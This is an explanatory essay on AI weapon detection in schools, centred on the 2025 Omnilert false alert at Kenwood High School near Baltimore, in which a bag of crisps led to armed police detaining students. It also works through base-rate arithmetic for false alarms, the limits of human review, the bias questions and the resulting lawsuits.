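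Early failures can also keep trust low after the fault that caused them is fixed. In an experiment with 300 trials, one group's trust in a system declined even though its reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, a group whose system improved from 70% to 100% came to trust it more. If a developer corrects a classifier's worst errors after release, its early users may not notice the improvement.

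According to McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the more common problem with imperfect aids is that users tend to disregard advice that might have helped them. People can also follow the same aid when it is wrong, and which mistake is worse depends on the consequences of each.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, for a lift home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. Omnilert, a program the school district uses to search security video for guns, flagged Allen as possibly carrying one. The table combines the official timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) with the dispatch time given in the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026).

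| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7.05–7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The police came in at least six cars, and many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, but found no gun.

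According to the lawsuit, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%, and Omnilert's monitoring staff had looked at an image and approved it before it reached the school. The Banner, a Baltimore news site, reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. All 15 should also have received the cancellation.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated. According to The Banner's account of the report, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

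By contrast, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun* that the principal overrode the cancellation. Either way, the principal does not seem to have fully trusted the detector. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, reports that the principal warned the school's officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon.

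### What the detector reacted to

The inspector general's report attributed the alert more to the student's "hand movement, including its position and angle" than to the crisps. It said Allen was holding an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at about hip or pocket level. An Omnilert spokesperson instead pointed to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Allen's own description, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025), was "two hands and one finger out".

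These accounts can all be true. A shiny bag with a finger extended beside it might have roughly the outline of a pistol. The grip may also have influenced the detector, since photographs of a drawn gun usually show a hand around it. If so, the grip was an incidental cue, like the muscular arms in Google's generated pictures of dumbbells. Running the detector on the same frames with the bag removed, and again with the bag held differently, would help distinguish between these explanations.

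Omnilert's program is built only to detect guns. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, it can report that a frame contains no gun, so it doesn't have to choose a wrong label for every unfamiliar object. The company has said that the program tells guns apart from phones, hand tools and common office objects, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

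A rival system, ZeroEyes, made a similar error at a Florida middle school, where it flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. The school went into lockdown, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. ZeroEyes also sends suspicious images to human reviewers, so the reviewers presumably failed to catch the error.

Allen is Black, and complaints to the inspector general had alleged that Omnilert singled out students of color. The inspector general found no racial bias. According to the Banner, the office reasoned that the software doesn't use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, a ZeroEyes spokesperson similarly said that a system without facial recognition carries no risk of bias from skin color.

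Neither argument rules out an effect of skin colour. The pixels that show a hand also show its colour, and changing the hand's colour changed Google's label for the photograph of a thermometer. Comparing false alarm rates for people with different skin colours holding the same objects would give better evidence. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He also questions whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which testing the software could not answer.

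### Why nearly all the alarms are false

The district has received thousands of alerts since it bought Omnilert in 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit and The New Republic describe this as a false alarm rate of about 99%, but a correct alert may not require a call, such as one for the gun on a police officer's belt. An alert that does bring the police can also be false. Hoodline (2025) reports that police searched Parkville High School, in the same district, after an Omnilert alert in November 2025 and found no weapon.

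Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when guns are very rare. Suppose that a district's cameras record ten million clips a year of someone holding something, and ten of those clips show a gun. The detector flags nine of the ten guns and wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the other clips. (All these numbers are invented.) It is right about 99.98% of the clips, but it produces about 2,000 false alarms for its nine correct ones. If $\pi$ is the share of clips that show a gun, $s$ the share of guns that the detector flags and $f$ the share of other clips that it flags, then

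$$P(\text{gun} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)} \approx \frac{9}{9 + 2000} \approx 0.45\%.$$

The table shows how this changes with a different detector or a different setting.

| Detector | Guns flagged, out of 10 | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Flags every gun | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Stricter cut-off | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
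| One false alarm per million clips | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Catching every gun barely improves the last column, because guns are so rare. In this example, a stricter cut-off removes 90% of the false alarms but also misses half the guns, and 97.6% of the remaining alarms are still false. For about half of its alarms to be real, the detector would have to make 200 times fewer false alarms than at the original cut-off, without missing any more guns.

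The same arithmetic applies to the 90% confidence rating. Suppose the developer calibrated the detector on a collection in which half the pictures showed guns. A rating of 90% then means that the evidence in the picture favours a gun by nine to one. If only one picture in 1,000 shows a gun where the school uses the detector, the odds become

$$9 \times \frac{1}{999} = \frac{9}{999},$$

which is a probability of about 0.9%. How Omnilert calculates its rating may be quite different, but if fewer than 1% of alerts are real, 90% can't be the usual chance that an alert shows a gun.

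A low rate of false alarms per camera can also add up to many across a district. Engel told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false alarms a day. The district has about 9,500 cameras, so each would average about one false alarm every two years. Someone testing a single camera for a month would probably see none.

Baltimore's city schools, a separate district, have published clearer figures for a different technology, Evolv's walk-through scanners. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners in 27 high schools check 14,000 entries each morning. About 30% set off an alert, or roughly 4,200 a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in part of the next. A school official took the low count as a sign that the scanners deter students from bringing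 weapons. The figures can't show whether that is true or how many weapons the scanners missed.

### What the human check can and cannot do

With so many false alarms, the school depends on people to sort them. In the invented district, a reviewer who cancelled all 2,009 alerts without looking at them would be right more than 99% of the time, but would also cancel all nine real ones. Reviewers would seldom learn from experience to break this habit, because months could pass between guns. The target experiments suggest that the detector's mistakes on objects people find easy to identify would make the habit worse. A reviewer who has cancelled hundreds of alerts for crisps and umbrellas may be too quick to overrule the detector on a dark or partly hidden object, where its alert might be useful.

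A careful reviewer who approves 95% of the real alerts and wrongly approves 5% of the false ones would still send the police about 100 false calls a year, along with between eight and nine real ones. A second reviewer with the same accuracy would cut the false calls to about five, but only if their mistakes were unrelated. A blurred image that fooled the first reviewer is more likely than most to fool the second.

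At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff approved the image, but a second check worked when three officials recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The process failed afterwards because the principal had also received the original alert and could pass it on without going through the people who had cancelled it. A longer distribution list means more people can either catch an error or act on it. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year and have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages.

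The police seem at first to have deferred to the AI. Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, says that all the officers had a photograph of one of the boys holding a bag of crisps. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun, US teenagers' lawsuit says*, Kelleher quotes Kamdang as saying that people "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment".

But the officers don't seem to have thought highly of the system. The New Republic reports that after they found no gun, one of them told the students that "AI is not the best", and another swore about Omnilert's alerts. They may have thought differently on the way there. Still, people can distrust a detector and act on its alarm anyway, because people could die if they ignore a real gun. This limits what we can predict from the laboratory experiments. Their participants mostly risked a small payment or a worse score, and the admissions experiment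 measured trust by asking people to choose a forecaster, not to respond to an emergency.

The warning also changed as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged a possible gun for review, and the principal's message expressed doubt, but the first officer arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That wording left out the doubt and the source. Even an officer who knew that almost all Omnilert alerts were false could not have taken that into account without knowing that the report came from an Omnilert alert.

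### Whose error it was

In October 2025, Omnilert said that its system had "operated as designed" because it had detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. Myriam Rogers, then the superintendent of schools, agreed that the program had done what it was supposed to do. Both statements appear in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*. They are accurate if the design accepts many false alarms to miss fewer guns. But then an alert means only that someone should look at a picture, and a rating of 90% gives a very different impression.

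The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, and the claims include unreasonable search, false imprisonment and negligence. No court has ruled on the claims yet. Omnilert responded with an apology, saying that what happened to the students "should not have happened". It also said that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

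The company also faces a lawsuit over the opposite error, filed in May 2026 by a student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert was running there in January 2025 when a student shot and killed another, but it did not detect the handgun. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, the complaint alleges that Omnilert later removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added warnings about false alerts.

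Omnilert says the gun in Nashville was never in view of a camera running its software. If so, making the detector more sensitive would not have helped, and would cause more false alarms everywhere. Hearing about the shooting might make a guard more reluctant to cancel an alert, and hearing about the crisps might make a guard more willing to, but neither event is good evidence of how often the detector is right. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that researchers don't yet know how well they work in the real world.

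The students want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. The district told TMZ that it still uses the system in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).
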